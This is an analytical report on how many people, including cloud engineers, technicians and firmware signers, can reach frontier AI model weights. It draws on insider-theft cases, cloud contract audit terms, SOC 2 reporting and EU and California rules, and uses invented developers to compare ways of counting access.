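Chen, in *Gawker* (2010), reported that David Barksdale, a site reliability engineer at Google's office in Kirkland, Washington, used his position for months to get into the accounts of at least four teenagers he had met through a local technology group. According to The Independent's *Google engineer fired for snooping on emails*, he went through emails and phone records, and families complained that he had used the data to harass the children.

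Google dismissed Barksdale in July 2010 and confirmed the dismissal in September, after *Gawker* published the story. Google said he had broken its privacy policies but, according to *Google fires engineer for violating privacy policies* (2010), did not say what he had done. The details therefore come from the press, not from Google or a court.

Barksdale's job came with access to users' accounts, so there was no need to break in. Google has since put more barriers between its engineers and its production systems, so the case is poor evidence of what a Google engineer could do today. It is better evidence about motive, because Barksdale seems to have acted alone and for personal reasons, while discussions of weight theft tend to assume a spy, a bribe or a rival's executive.

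Google learned of the abuse because the victims complained. A developer might get no such warning if somebody copied its weights and kept quiet, because the original files would still be there and the service would run as before.

In a statement quoted in The Register's *Google dismisses engineer who violated privacy policy* (2010), Google said it carefully controlled the number of employees with access to its systems, but did not give the number.

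### Linwei Ding and Google's AI infrastructure

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (US Department of Justice, 2024), his job included writing software that helped GPUs run efficiently for Google and its cloud customers. The job gave him permission to see confidential information about the data centers' hardware, the software that manages them and the AI models they support. He was thus a cloud provider's engineer with authorized access, although the material he took belonged to Google and not to a customer.

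Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding copied material from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop. He then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the total at more than 2,000 pages, covering Google's TPU and GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Around June 2022, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, and he later founded his own company in China.

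Google's monitoring missed Ding's earlier uploads and detected only the files he uploaded on December 2, 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he did not mention the earlier uploads. About three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself as a start-up's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Its investigators then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old.

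The investigators also saw video of another employee scanning Ding's badge at the entrance to his building on days when he was in China, which made it look as though he was at work. Because an entry log records only which badge was scanned, a provider that uses badge records to count who has been in a server hall could make the same mistake.

Weights would have been much harder to take in this way. Even at a generous megabyte per page, 2,000 pages come to two gigabytes, or one five-hundredth the size of a one-terabyte model. A limit on outgoing data that stopped someone from copying the model might not slow down someone copying documents, and it would not stop someone from taking an encryption key.

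In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20, the judge threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government.

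Former Google engineer Ding was sentenced on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

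The judge's ruling described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Google logged file transfers, compared badge records with login locations and restricted network access from China, yet the theft continued for almost a year, and a more careful insider might have continued for longer.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

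The US Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft depends on engineers in China, India and the European Union, so it had them work through "digital escorts", workers in the United States with security clearances. An engineer would briefly describe a job, such as updating a firewall, and the escort would paste the engineer's commands into the government's system. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, revealed the practice in July 2025.

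Microsoft said its global workers had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". This was true in a narrow sense, since only the escort was logged in, but many escorts did not know enough to judge the commands. One told ProPublica that they trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious but "really can't tell". A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system agreed that an escort would not recognize a malicious script with a harmless name.

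A list of people with authorized access would have included the escort but not the engineer, who decided what the commands did. The engineer still had less power than a login would have given, because even an inexperienced escort might question a routine repair that copied several terabytes to an outside address. The escort would be less likely to notice a command that weakened a security setting for someone else to exploit later.

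The two-person approval rules at Google and Anthropic face the same problem, because they add little protection if the second person cannot follow what the first is doing. A fellow engineer at Google can presumably judge the work better than an escort can, and a staffing company supplied some of the escorts.

ProPublica found a serious exposure but reported no theft. A former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the program said audit logs and other safeguards left only minimal risk. Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the National Security Agency, said he and his former colleagues "would love to have had access like that". Both could be right, since an arrangement that attracts spies may also leave a record of what they do, though the record helps only if somebody who understands the commands reads it.

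The Pentagon's ignorance of the arrangement is perhaps more worrying for AI developers. Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement, and ProPublica later obtained the security plan that the company had submitted in February 2025. The 125-page plan described escorts about two-thirds of the way through. In it, Microsoft wrote that screened operators would accompany "non-screened personnel", but did not mention that some of these personnel were foreigners working abroad or that the escorts could be contractors. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Defense Department, had never heard of the practice and called the situation a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

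The Defense Department is a very large customer with a formal process for reviewing its suppliers, yet for nearly a decade its senior officials did not know who was directing work on its systems. An AI developer that asks a cloud company how many people have access to its servers could likewise get an accurate but incomplete answer.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems in July 2025. In September, the Pentagon banned the practice for all its technology suppliers and, ProPublica reported, told them to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers. Congress then added a ban to that year's defense bill. The resulting law covers anyone based in China or another adversarial country, according to Dudley and Burke (2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*).

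The new rules apply to the Pentagon's systems, not to the commercial clouds where most AI models run. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud. Amazon and Google would not say on the record whether they use escorts, and Oracle did not reply. All four companies rent computing power to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Contractors who reached Anthropic's models

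AI developers pay outside companies to write and rate answers used in training. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at such companies had obtained an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, they had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform.

The contractors used the key on models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was running without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that this kind of access was possible for several weeks, and that Mythos Preview was accessible for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and cut it off within 90 minutes.

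Anthropic reported that nobody had taken weights or customer data. This is plausible because someone with an API key can send prompts and read the answers, but the weights stay on the server. The contractors could have misused the model or collected its answers to train another one, but they could not have run it without Anthropic. They would not count as people with access to the weights unless they had another way into the servers.

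The case is still relevant to staff who do count as having access to model weights. Anthropic left the vetting of contractors to its vendors, and later acknowledged that before April 2026 someone seeking to misuse its models could probably have got a job at one of those vendors. A developer that rents a site from a cloud company also depends on that company to vet the technicians there, and the possible loss is larger.

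### How the cases came to light

| Case | Access held | Misuse or exposure | First sign of trouble | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barksdale, Google | Users' accounts, through the job | Read at least four minors' accounts | Complaints from families | Dismissal |
| Ding, Google | Confidential technical files, through the job | Copied more than 2,000 pages | Google's monitoring, after 18 months | Prison sentence of just under a year; appeal pending |
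| Digital escorts, Microsoft | Indirect control of Pentagon systems | Exposure, with no proven theft | Journalists | Pentagon ban and a new law |
| Contractors at Anthropic's vendors | Rating work on assigned models | Used other models with an improperly obtained key | An outside tip | Anthropic closed the route |

People outside the company raised the alarm in three of the four cases, and in Ding's case the company's monitoring missed most of the theft until it learned of his conference appearance. Cases that outsiders notice are likely to be overrepresented in the public record, so these four don't show that internal monitoring rarely works. A company that catches an employee early can dismiss them without the public hearing of it. When Google confirmed Barksdale's dismissal, two months after it happened, it also confirmed that it had dismissed another employee for a similar breach.

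None of the four cases involved a data-center technician or an employee of an outside chip vendor. Ding comes closest to a vendor employee, because Google designs its own TPUs and he took their specifications, but he did not use the power to change what customers' chips run. Thefts by technicians may be especially hard to recognize. If a failed drive goes missing on the way to the shredder, the provider may blame poor bookkeeping and may not know whose data was on it.

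No one in these four cases took model weights either. Weights have leaked before, but these cases don't show whether an employee of a cloud or hardware company has ever stolen any.

### Why the cases give no rate

A single confirmed case is enough to show that people in a given job sometimes abuse their access. Given the Barksdale case, a developer can't reasonably leave reliability engineers out of its count of people with access to the weights just because their employer trusts them. It would have to argue that technical controls now prevent them from reaching the weights.

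To calculate how often such abuse happens, one needs the number of abuses, the number of people who had access and how long they had it. Suppose a provider has had two known abuses in ten years. If 500 people had access throughout, that is one abuse per 2,500 person-years. If 20,000 people had access, it is one per 100,000. If only one abuse in ten is discovered, the first figure becomes one per 250. A workforce of 2,000 could therefore expect anywhere from eight abuses a year to one every 50 years.

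Google has not published how many people had Barksdale's level of access in 2010 or Ding's in 2022, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate of abuse. Even if they could, the rate for one kind of abuse would not apply to another. Reading a teenager's email takes a few minutes and no accomplice, while stealing a frontier model may take technical skill, a buyer and a way to move a terabyte unnoticed. But the weights are worth far more, so they may tempt people who would never read a stranger's email.

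Three years without a theft would be fairly good evidence against yearly thefts but weak evidence against rarer ones, which could be just as damaging. If thefts happened at random, on average once a year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in a given three-year period. If they averaged one every three years, the chance would be 37%.

That calculation also assumes that the company would notice every theft. Anthropic had reason to doubt this kind of assumption in 2026, when it discovered that its biological filters had been off for its feedback contractors for eleven months. The same fault had switched off the logging that might have revealed the problem. Anthropic concluded that it was more likely than it had thought to have similar failures it did not know about.

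## What contracts and audit reports let a developer know

Cloud providers do not publish how many of their staff have access to customers' systems, and an AI developer that rents from them may know little more than outsiders do. The developer can list its own employees who have access to the weights, but it would need the provider's records to list the provider's employees who do.

### Whose names a developer can look up

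A developer controls access through an identity system, a directory of accounts that records what each account may do. An administrator can list by name the people who can read the weight files by looking up which roles have that permission and which accounts have those roles. The list can be wrong, for example if someone has copied the files to a folder with looser permissions.

The cloud provider's engineers are missing from this list because they sign in through the provider's directory. A technician may need only a badge, and the badge system belongs to the provider or the site's operator. The people who sign a vendor's firmware have accounts at the vendor.

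The directory does include some outsiders. A developer can give a contractor an account, and Karnofsky's comments implied that some employees of Anthropic's partners have authorized access to Claude's weights. But people who could gain access through software may not be listed. If a developer lets a provider's backup service read its storage, the directory has one entry for the service, however many of the provider's engineers can change the service's code.

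### What standard cloud terms offer

The providers evidently have much of the missing information. In its April data protection addendum, Microsoft (2025) promises to keep "a record of personnel authorized to access Microsoft systems" that contain customers' data. Each of these people has a separate login, and only identified individuals may enter the buildings. Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* describes a badge system that records when each person passes through the outer doors, the loading areas and other critical points. Employees and contractors can both request a badge, but their manager and the data center's director must approve it.

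AWS (2025) makes similar promises for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate set of data centers for customers who want European control of their data. It logs and audits physical access, and it reviews staff privileges on its network at least once a quarter.

None of these promises gives customers a right to see the records. Instead, customers get audit reports and limited rights to an audit of their own.

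| Provider | What the customer receives | The customer's own audit |
|---|---|---|
| AWS (European Sovereign Cloud) | Security certificates and auditors' reports, under a nondisclosure agreement | By default, the yearly audit that AWS already arranges |
| Google Cloud | Security certificates and auditors' reports | Only where privacy law requires it; Google may charge a fee |
| Microsoft | Auditors' reports, in confidence | Only where the reports cannot meet the customer's data-protection requirements; the customer pays |

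AWS's version gives the customer the least. The customer exercises its right to an audit "by instructing AWS to carry out the audit" that AWS's chosen auditor already performs every year. If the customer asks for something different and AWS refuses, the customer can end the contract. Ending the contract is a weak remedy for a developer with hundreds of thousands of chips at one site. The promise to share audit reports is also common outside Europe. Law Insider's *Common use of Audit Reports Clause in Contracts* lists AWS's clause in 20 contracts.

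Google allows inspections "if required under Applicable Privacy Law", and it can reject an auditor who is a competitor or poorly qualified. Microsoft agrees to open the relevant systems, buildings and documents to an independent firm once the two sides have settled the scope and fees. An auditor with that access could presumably ask to see the record of authorized personnel.

All three of these rights come from privacy rules, which fit model weights badly. AWS promises to help secure all of the customer's content, including any weights, but its European terms apply the audit clauses to personal data that the customer has uploaded, so the right to audit covers less than the promise. A developer could argue that its weights contain personal data, because models sometimes repeat details about real people from their training texts, but it probably wouldn't want to, since the same argument would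 bring the weights under privacy law.

Customers also learn which other companies handle their data. AWS publishes a list of these "sub-processors", which includes Amazon's own subsidiaries and outside contractors. Google gives the names, locations and activities of its sub-processors, and at least 30 days' notice before a new one starts. A developer can therefore find out that a firm works on a service, but not how many of its employees do. A firm that only repairs circuit boards might not be listed, because its work does not involve processing personal data.

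AWS also installs its servers in customers' own buildings, through a service called Outposts. The customer controls entry there, so a developer using Outposts could count everyone who comes to work on the equipment. However, AWS requires the customer to admit its chosen personnel promptly and forbids the customer to make them sign anything first. The terms of any such document are "void even if signed by AWS personnel", so the developer could not hold each technician to a personal promise of secrecy.

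In its terms, Microsoft agrees to supply information that a customer reasonably requests about its security practices. A developer could use this term to ask how many people are authorized to access the systems that hold its weights. Microsoft might give a number, or it might reply that the request goes beyond practices and policies.

### Contracts that large developers negotiate

The biggest AI developers are unlikely to rely on standard terms alone. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 26, 2026), the filing for its planned public share sale, has 33 documents attached. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports financial terms from these documents, including that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets and that Amazon caps its stake in Anthropic at 12%.

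These terms show that Anthropic's agreements with its hosts go far beyond a standard cloud contract, but they concern money and don't show whether Anthropic may inspect a data center or ask who works there. Anthropic also wrote in 2025 that its partners must have security controls equivalent to its own, and it would be odd to require that without a way to check. Anthropic may well have better audit rights than an ordinary customer, but this is an inference.

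According to a passage from a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing at its Colossus sites, with a lower fee in the first two months. A customer who spends that much has the bargaining power to ask for a good deal of information. But either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so if Anthropic gave notice over a staff list, it would have three months to find the same capacity elsewhere.

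Managed services pose a separate difficulty. On Amazon Bedrock, the standard audit rights belong to the business that sends prompts to Claude, so Anthropic's rights over the copy of the weights that Amazon operates must come from its own agreement with Amazon.

### How a SOC 2 report treats suppliers

Most audit reports that providers hand out are System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, a format set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For a SOC 2 report, a company describes a system and the controls that protect it, and an independent accountant gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often a year.

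A SOC 3 report is a shorter, public version of a SOC 2 report. In AWS's *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024), which covers the year to September 2024, management takes responsibility for identifying the system and describing its boundaries. The audited company therefore decides, at least at first, where the system ends, though the accountant can object if the description is misleading.

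In this format, a subservice organization is a supplier whose controls a company needs in order to keep its commitments to customers. A cloud provider that hosts a developer's weights would normally qualify. The company can then choose between two methods.

Under the carve-out method, the company names the service it buys and leaves the supplier's controls out of the audit. It lists the controls it assumes the supplier has, which accountants call complementary subservice organization controls. For example, it might assume that the hosting provider admits only authorized people to its data centers. The accountant tests how the company monitors the supplier, such as whether someone reads the supplier's own SOC 2 report each year, but does not test the supplier's controls. The accountant's opinion therefore depends on the assumption that those controls exist and work.

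Under the inclusive method, the audit also covers the supplier's relevant controls. The supplier has to describe its part of the system, sign a statement about its controls and let the accountant test them. A cloud provider has little reason to do this for each customer when it can give them all the same report, so companies normally use the carve-out method for cloud hosting.

Neither method is designed to count the people who have access. The accountant tests whether somebody approved each person's access and whether the company removed it when the person left, so a provider with 2,000 administrators can pass as easily as one with 20.

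One Microsoft contract has a similar exclusion. Part of Microsoft's Purview service scans data that customers keep on other companies' clouds, and its audit commitments for that part "do not extend to third-party computers" or to third parties' data centers. Those companies' standard terms apply to their computers and data centers.

A SOC 2 accountant may also have no reason to ask about weights. The Foundation for American Innovation found that SOC 2 and similar standards fail, among other things, to define weights and checkpoints as critical data. An accountant could test access to a storage system without noticing that one folder contains a complete frontier model.

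Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had tried to align its security program broadly with SOC 2 Type 2 and two international standards, and to extend them to cover risks to model weights. That is sensible, but even if a developer follows SOC 2 closely, its own auditor's tests can leave out its providers' staff.

### One developer's report

The developer in the earlier example, here called Larkfield, has authorized 40 employees to access its weights, which run on rented servers. Two of the cloud provider's engineers can read the servers' memory, and ten technicians can remove the drives. Suppose the technicians work for a separate company that operates the building, and Larkfield hires an accountant for a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

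1. Larkfield describes its system. It names the cloud provider as a subservice organization and chooses the carve-out method.
2. The accountant asks for everyone who can access the weights. Larkfield exports 40 names from its identity system. The accountant picks 15 of them and finds an approved request for each.
3. Larkfield has no data center, so it has no controls on entry to one. It lists an assumption that the provider admits only authorized people.
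4. The accountant checks that Larkfield monitors the provider. A security manager read the provider's SOC 2 report in March and signed a form to confirm it, so Larkfield passes.
5. The provider's report covers the two engineers, in a sense. The provider's accountant took 25 approvals of administrator access from across the company and found them all in order. The report gives no names and no total.
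6. The provider used the carve-out method too, and left out the company that operates the building. The ten technicians are therefore the subject of a third report, and Larkfield has no contract with the company that could supply it.

Larkfield can now state that an independent accountant tested access to its weights and that 40 people have it. Everyone involved may have been honest and competent, but the count omits the 12 outsiders because each company described a system that included only its own staff and relied on another company's report for the rest.

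Another audit of the same type would still leave them out. Larkfield would do better to ask the provider for separate totals for engineers and technicians, and to have the provider get the technician count from the site operator.

### Rules that do reach suppliers' staff

Police forces get more information about their suppliers' employees than AI developers seem to. The FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) division sets a security policy for data such as fingerprints and criminal histories. Anyone who can reach this data unencrypted and without an escort, including a supplier's employees, must first pass a fingerprint-based background check. A contractor's employees also personally sign a certification, a sort of document that AWS forbids Outposts customers to demand. Microsoft accepts the policy for certain government cloud services under a separate CJIS agreement.

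The FBI's test is close to a test of effective access, because it depends on whether a person could see readable data. If a police force encrypts its files and keeps the keys, the provider's technicians generally don't need a background check. The same exemption would make sense for a developer's stored checkpoints if they are encrypted this way, but not for an ordinary server running a model.

The CJIS policy can also produce a count of approved people, because the supplier has to identify each employee so that officials can run the check. Version 5.9, from 2020, required the agency granting access to keep a list of the people it had approved and to show it to the responsible state officer on request. The list is for officials, not the public. It might also include more people than work on one police force's servers, because a provider has good reason to get a large pool of engineers approved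 in advance.

Government cloud regions mostly restrict staff access by category. AWS states that US citizens on US soil operate its GovCloud regions, which it built for sensitive government work. From this, a customer can learn what kind of people have access but not how many.

AWS's European Sovereign Cloud has a similar rule, which AWS includes in the contract as a warranty. Staff who run the services and the computing infrastructure must work for an Amazon company registered in the EU, be EU residents or citizens, and be in the EU while they do the job. AWS also states that its personnel outside the EU have no technical means of reaching customers' content. A customer cannot tell from these terms even roughly how many staff qualify.

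The warranty requires the people who operate the infrastructure to be AWS employees, but the same terms allow AWS to use subcontractors. AWS does not specify whether replacing a failed drive counts as operating the infrastructure. If it doesn't, a contractor's technician could do that work without breaching the warranty.

Security clearances involve more disclosure. The government investigates each person by name before granting a clearance, so it could count a supplier's cleared staff. A developer whose model runs in a classified region would not automatically receive that count.

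| Rule | Who must qualify | What the supplier discloses | Does it yield a number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJIS policy | People with unescorted access to unencrypted police data | Names and fingerprints, to officials | Yes, for officials |
| US government cloud regions | Staff who operate the region | That they meet the citizenship rule | No |
| Classified cloud regions | Staff who need a clearance | Names and personal histories, to the government | The government could produce one |
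| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Staff who operate the services and infrastructure | A warranty that they meet the EU rule | No |

A rule about categories is also easier to satisfy on paper. Microsoft's digital escorts met the Pentagon's requirements, but they entered commands written by engineers in China who did not. The CJIS policy requires a background check only for unescorted access, so it would have a similar weakness if an escort could not judge the work.

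CJIS shows that suppliers can identify their staff to a customer when the law makes it a condition of the business. An AI developer might not get the same terms, because a police force has a government rule behind it and a provider that refuses loses a whole class of customers.

### Why developers' counts leave suppliers' staff out

Contracts and security reports document some of the reasons for the omission. Others are inferences about what a developer would want, since the documents record the conditions a developer works under but not its motives.

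The best documented reason is that developers define access as having permission, as RAND does in its limits. A count drawn from Anthropic's approval system would leave out anyone who could reach the weights another way.

The standard terms entitle customers to reports rather than staff records, so there is documentary evidence that developers on those terms lack the data. For the largest developers, this is only a guess, because their contracts may give them much more. When a developer leaves out the figures, outsiders cannot tell whether it withheld them or never received them.

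AWS and Microsoft both treat their audit reports as their own confidential information, so a developer that found a staff total in one could not publish it without permission. This does not fully excuse a developer for saying nothing, because it could ask for that permission or state that its count excludes suppliers' staff, which would reveal nothing confidential.

Changing rosters probably also discourage developers from counting these staff, though this is an inference. If a site has 200 technicians and replaces five of them each month, 200 people have access on any given day, but 260 have had it at some point in the year. Providers already update their own records as people come and go, so a developer could ask for the total on a fixed date.

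Security may be one reason for a developer not to disclose how many supplier staff can access the weights. Anthropic cited public safety when it redacted part of its February 2026 description of the two-person approval rule, so it does withhold some details about who can reach the weights. Whether it would withhold a supplier headcount for the same reason is a guess. A total would reveal much less than a list of names, which would tell a spy whom to approach, though a very small total might suggest that a few bribes would be enough.

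Incentives are the only basis for inferring that a developer would prefer to publish a low figure. If Larkfield asked its suppliers and published a count of 52, it would look less secure than a rival with the same arrangements that published 40. It would also have to explain the 12 outsiders to customers and investors who had never thought about them. Larkfield would lose nothing by being thorough if its rival had to count the same people.

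## Rules for counting, tested on one example

A European code of practice, a California law and a draft technical standard all deal with the theft of model weights, but none requires a developer to count the people who can access the weights. They differ in who they apply to, and some of their wording covers people the developer never authorized.

### Whom the existing rules cover

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models pose "systemic risk". Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commit to particular ways of meeting those duties. According to the Commission, the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Enforcement starts on August 2, 2026, or a year later for models released before August 2025, according to an online guide, the EU Artificial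 Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Code's broadest wording is in its rule on background checks, which requires signatories to check "employees and contractors that have or might reasonably obtain" read or write access to unreleased weights, or to the systems that manage access to them. The security commitments apply until the developer deletes the weights or lets the public download them, so they should cover commercial models too.

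The phrase "might reasonably obtain" covers more people than those on a list of permissions. It would include a researcher who has never asked for the weights but would get them on request, and an administrator who could edit the list. "Reasonably" presumably excludes someone who would need a long and skilled attack to get them.

It is less clear whether a technician at a rented site is one of the "contractors", a word the Code's glossary does not define. The technician works for a cloud company, which is a contractor in the sense that it has a contract with the developer. But the stated aim of the checks is to stop insiders who try "to gain work-related access with the Signatory", which describes a spy applying for a job at the developer better than it describes a cloud company's technician. However, the glossary defines insider threats by access to sensitive resources and does not require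 the insider to be an employee. This supports including the technician, so a developer could defend either reading.

The rules on buildings are clearer. Signatories must restrict entry to data centers to "required personnel only" and regularly inspect the sites for unauthorized people and devices. The entry restriction covers technicians, whoever employs them. The European Commission also expects signatories to recheck who has authorization at least every six months, and to limit the number of people whose access to the weights has no safeguards against copying, but it sets no figure for that limit. Signatories must keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, but they don't have to count the people who could access the weights.

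California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), is vaguer. Its main duties apply to companies that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer by "internal or external parties".

That phrase avoids the argument about who is an insider, because it covers a technician either way. But the law only requires a developer to describe its approach, so a paragraph on cybersecurity that never mentions cloud staff could satisfy it.

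SB 53's ban on misleading statements may matter more for a published count. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. If a developer announced that 90 people can access its weights, knowing that 25 cloud engineers also can, California might have a case against it. The developer would be much safer if it wrote "90 of our employees", and safer still if it published no number.

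Enforcement would be difficult if nobody outside the company could check the number. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without outside verification, California may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It also notes that bills introduced in Illinois and Michigan would require third-party audits.

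The draft SL5 Standard comes closest to producing a count. Its name refers to RAND's highest security level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group that includes AI companies, data-center operators and chip providers. Thiergart and colleagues would have a developer assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Only people at the top level could enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Vendors' staff would need a continuous escort, and their actions would be logged.

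The same levels apply to outside engineers who develop critical components. A developer would also keep an inventory of its suppliers, but the inventory would list companies and products, not people. A developer that followed the whole draft would have many of the names it needed for a count, though the draft includes no instruction to add them up.

### An invented developer

Westmere, an invented developer, runs one model on rented servers at a single site. It has authorized 90 employees to access the weights. Twenty-five engineers at the cloud provider have no permission from Westmere but can give themselves administrator access to the servers and read the weights in memory. The provider and the site's operator employ 400 technicians who can enter the server halls. Eight people at a firmware vendor can each release an update alone, and Westmere's servers install those updates automatically.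 Nobody belongs to more than one group.

| Counting rule | People included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized people only | Westmere's authorized employees | 90 |
| Add remote access | Also cloud engineers who can give themselves access | 115 |
| Add physical and firmware access | Also technicians and firmware signers | 523 |
| Report by group | All four groups, with unknowns stated | 90, 25, 400 and 8 |

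### Counting authorized people only

Westmere can vouch for the figure of 90 because it knows everyone on the list, approved each person, and can remove 20 of them next week. RAND's suggested limits apply to this kind of access, probably because a limit is only useful if the developer can meet it. Westmere has much less influence over how many technicians its provider employs.

But Westmere could lower the figure by moving work to another company. Suppose it puts the model on a managed service and withdraws permission from 60 of its employees, whose work passes to 60 of the provider's engineers. The count falls from 90 to 30, but just as many people can copy the weights, and Westmere has vetted far fewer of them.

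A defender of this rule could reply that it measures only how strictly a developer controls its own staff, and that contracts and audits should cover the provider. That is reasonable if Westmere reports "90 employees", but not if the question is how many people can access the weights.

### Adding people who can give themselves remote access

A thief with standing permission has very little advantage over a colleague who can switch on the same permission in five minutes. Anthropic accepts something like this by including people who can request access in its definition of a sophisticated insider. Remote access is also well suited to theft, because an engineer can copy files without going near the building. Westmere might be able to get the number, since the provider's systems record which engineers can take on which powers.

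But "can give themselves access" covers different situations. One engineer may need only to type a command, another may need a colleague's approval, and a third could get in only by secretly changing the provider's software over several months. Depending on which of these situations it includes, Westmere might count none of the provider's engineers, 25, or 200.

Westmere could deal with this by publishing a test. For instance, it could count anyone who could get a readable copy of the weights within a day, acting alone and using only the powers their job gives them. It could give a separate figure for people who would need one colleague's approval. The one-day limit is arbitrary, but readers would at least know what the number meant.

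Leaving out the eight firmware signers is harder to justify. They too can affect the servers remotely, and their code may have more power over a machine than an engineer's login does. A firmware attack arguably takes longer and leaves a signed file as evidence, which may make signers less likely to try one but doesn't mean they lack access.

### Adding everyone with physical or firmware access

The best reason for counting everyone is that each exclusion relies on some protection working. Westmere can leave out its technicians only if the drives are encrypted, the keys are stored elsewhere and nobody has attached a device to a running server. Researchers have broken some of the relevant protections with cheap equipment. It seems prudent to keep people on the list until somebody shows that they can be removed.

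Nevo, who worked on RAND's report, offers some expert support for taking these groups seriously. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for better hardware security partly because of "insiders with legitimate physical access". Nevo also wants physical access to a future high-security data center limited to vetted people who are needed to run it.

However, the total of 523 barely changes when Westmere does more to protect its weights. If Westmere halves its list of authorized employees, the total falls by only 9%. If it encrypts every drive, the total does not change at all, because the same technicians still enter the halls. Moving to a building with 800 technicians would raise the total to 923, even if the new building had better guards.

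There is also no obvious place to stop counting, since cleaners, guards, disposal firms and the vendor's programmers all have some claim to be included. Supporters can reply that a large number is a useful warning about how many people a developer depends on, but the count would be more useful if it fell when the danger did.

### Reporting each group separately

Westmere could instead publish something like this:

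- 90 employees with permission to access the weights, from Westmere's own records on December 1
- 25 cloud engineers who can give themselves access, according to the provider
- About 400 technicians who can enter the halls, by the site operator's estimate; the drives they handle are encrypted
- 8 people who can release firmware alone at one vendor; the network-card vendor did not answer

A breakdown by group lets readers who think technicians are harmless leave them out, and it shows readers who worry about firmware that part of the answer is missing. It also shows a rise in cloud engineers even if Westmere cuts its own staff, whereas a total could hide it. RAND argued that outsiders need a shared understanding of how a company's security measures translate into actual security, and a breakdown helps with that more than a total does.

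The figures might also help a spy. A group of eight people at a named vendor is an attractive target, and Nevo suggests that people who could undermine security single-handedly may one day need special protection. Westmere could reduce this risk by leaving out the vendors' names and publishing ranges such as "fewer than ten", while giving a regulator the exact figures. In Europe, those figures could go in the report that signatories of the Code must already send to the European Commission's AI Office describing their security measures. Signatories can redact that report only where national security law requires it, but can leave sensitive details out of the summary they publish.

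Another objection is that a developer could avoid asking how many technicians its provider employs and then report the number as "unknown". The rule therefore works only if the developer must also state whom it asked, when, and what reply it got. Even then, some developers will get better answers because they spend more with their suppliers, so a gap in the figures is not always a sign of carelessness.

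Many readers will add up the figures anyway, but anyone who sees the total of 523 can check the breakdown and find that technicians make up most of it.

### Why the total misleads

Adding people into one total treats them as equally likely to steal the weights. To see how much this matters, suppose each technician has a 0.001% chance of stealing them each year and everyone else has a 0.1% chance. These rates are invented, and nobody has the data to estimate the real ones.

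The 400 technicians would then account for 0.004 expected thefts a year (400 × 0.00001), and the other 123 people would account for 0.123 (123 × 0.001). The total would be 0.127, or about one theft every eight years. Technicians are 76% of the people but account for about 3% of the expected thefts.

If the technicians' chance is instead 0.05%, half of everyone else's, their expected thefts rise to 0.2 a year and the total rises to 0.323, so their share is about 62%.

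| Group | People | Share of people | Share of expected thefts if technicians' chance is 0.001% | Share if it is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized employees | 90 | 17% | 71% | 28% |
| Cloud engineers | 25 | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Technicians | 400 | 76% | 3% | 62% |
| Firmware signers | 8 | 2% | 6% | 2% |

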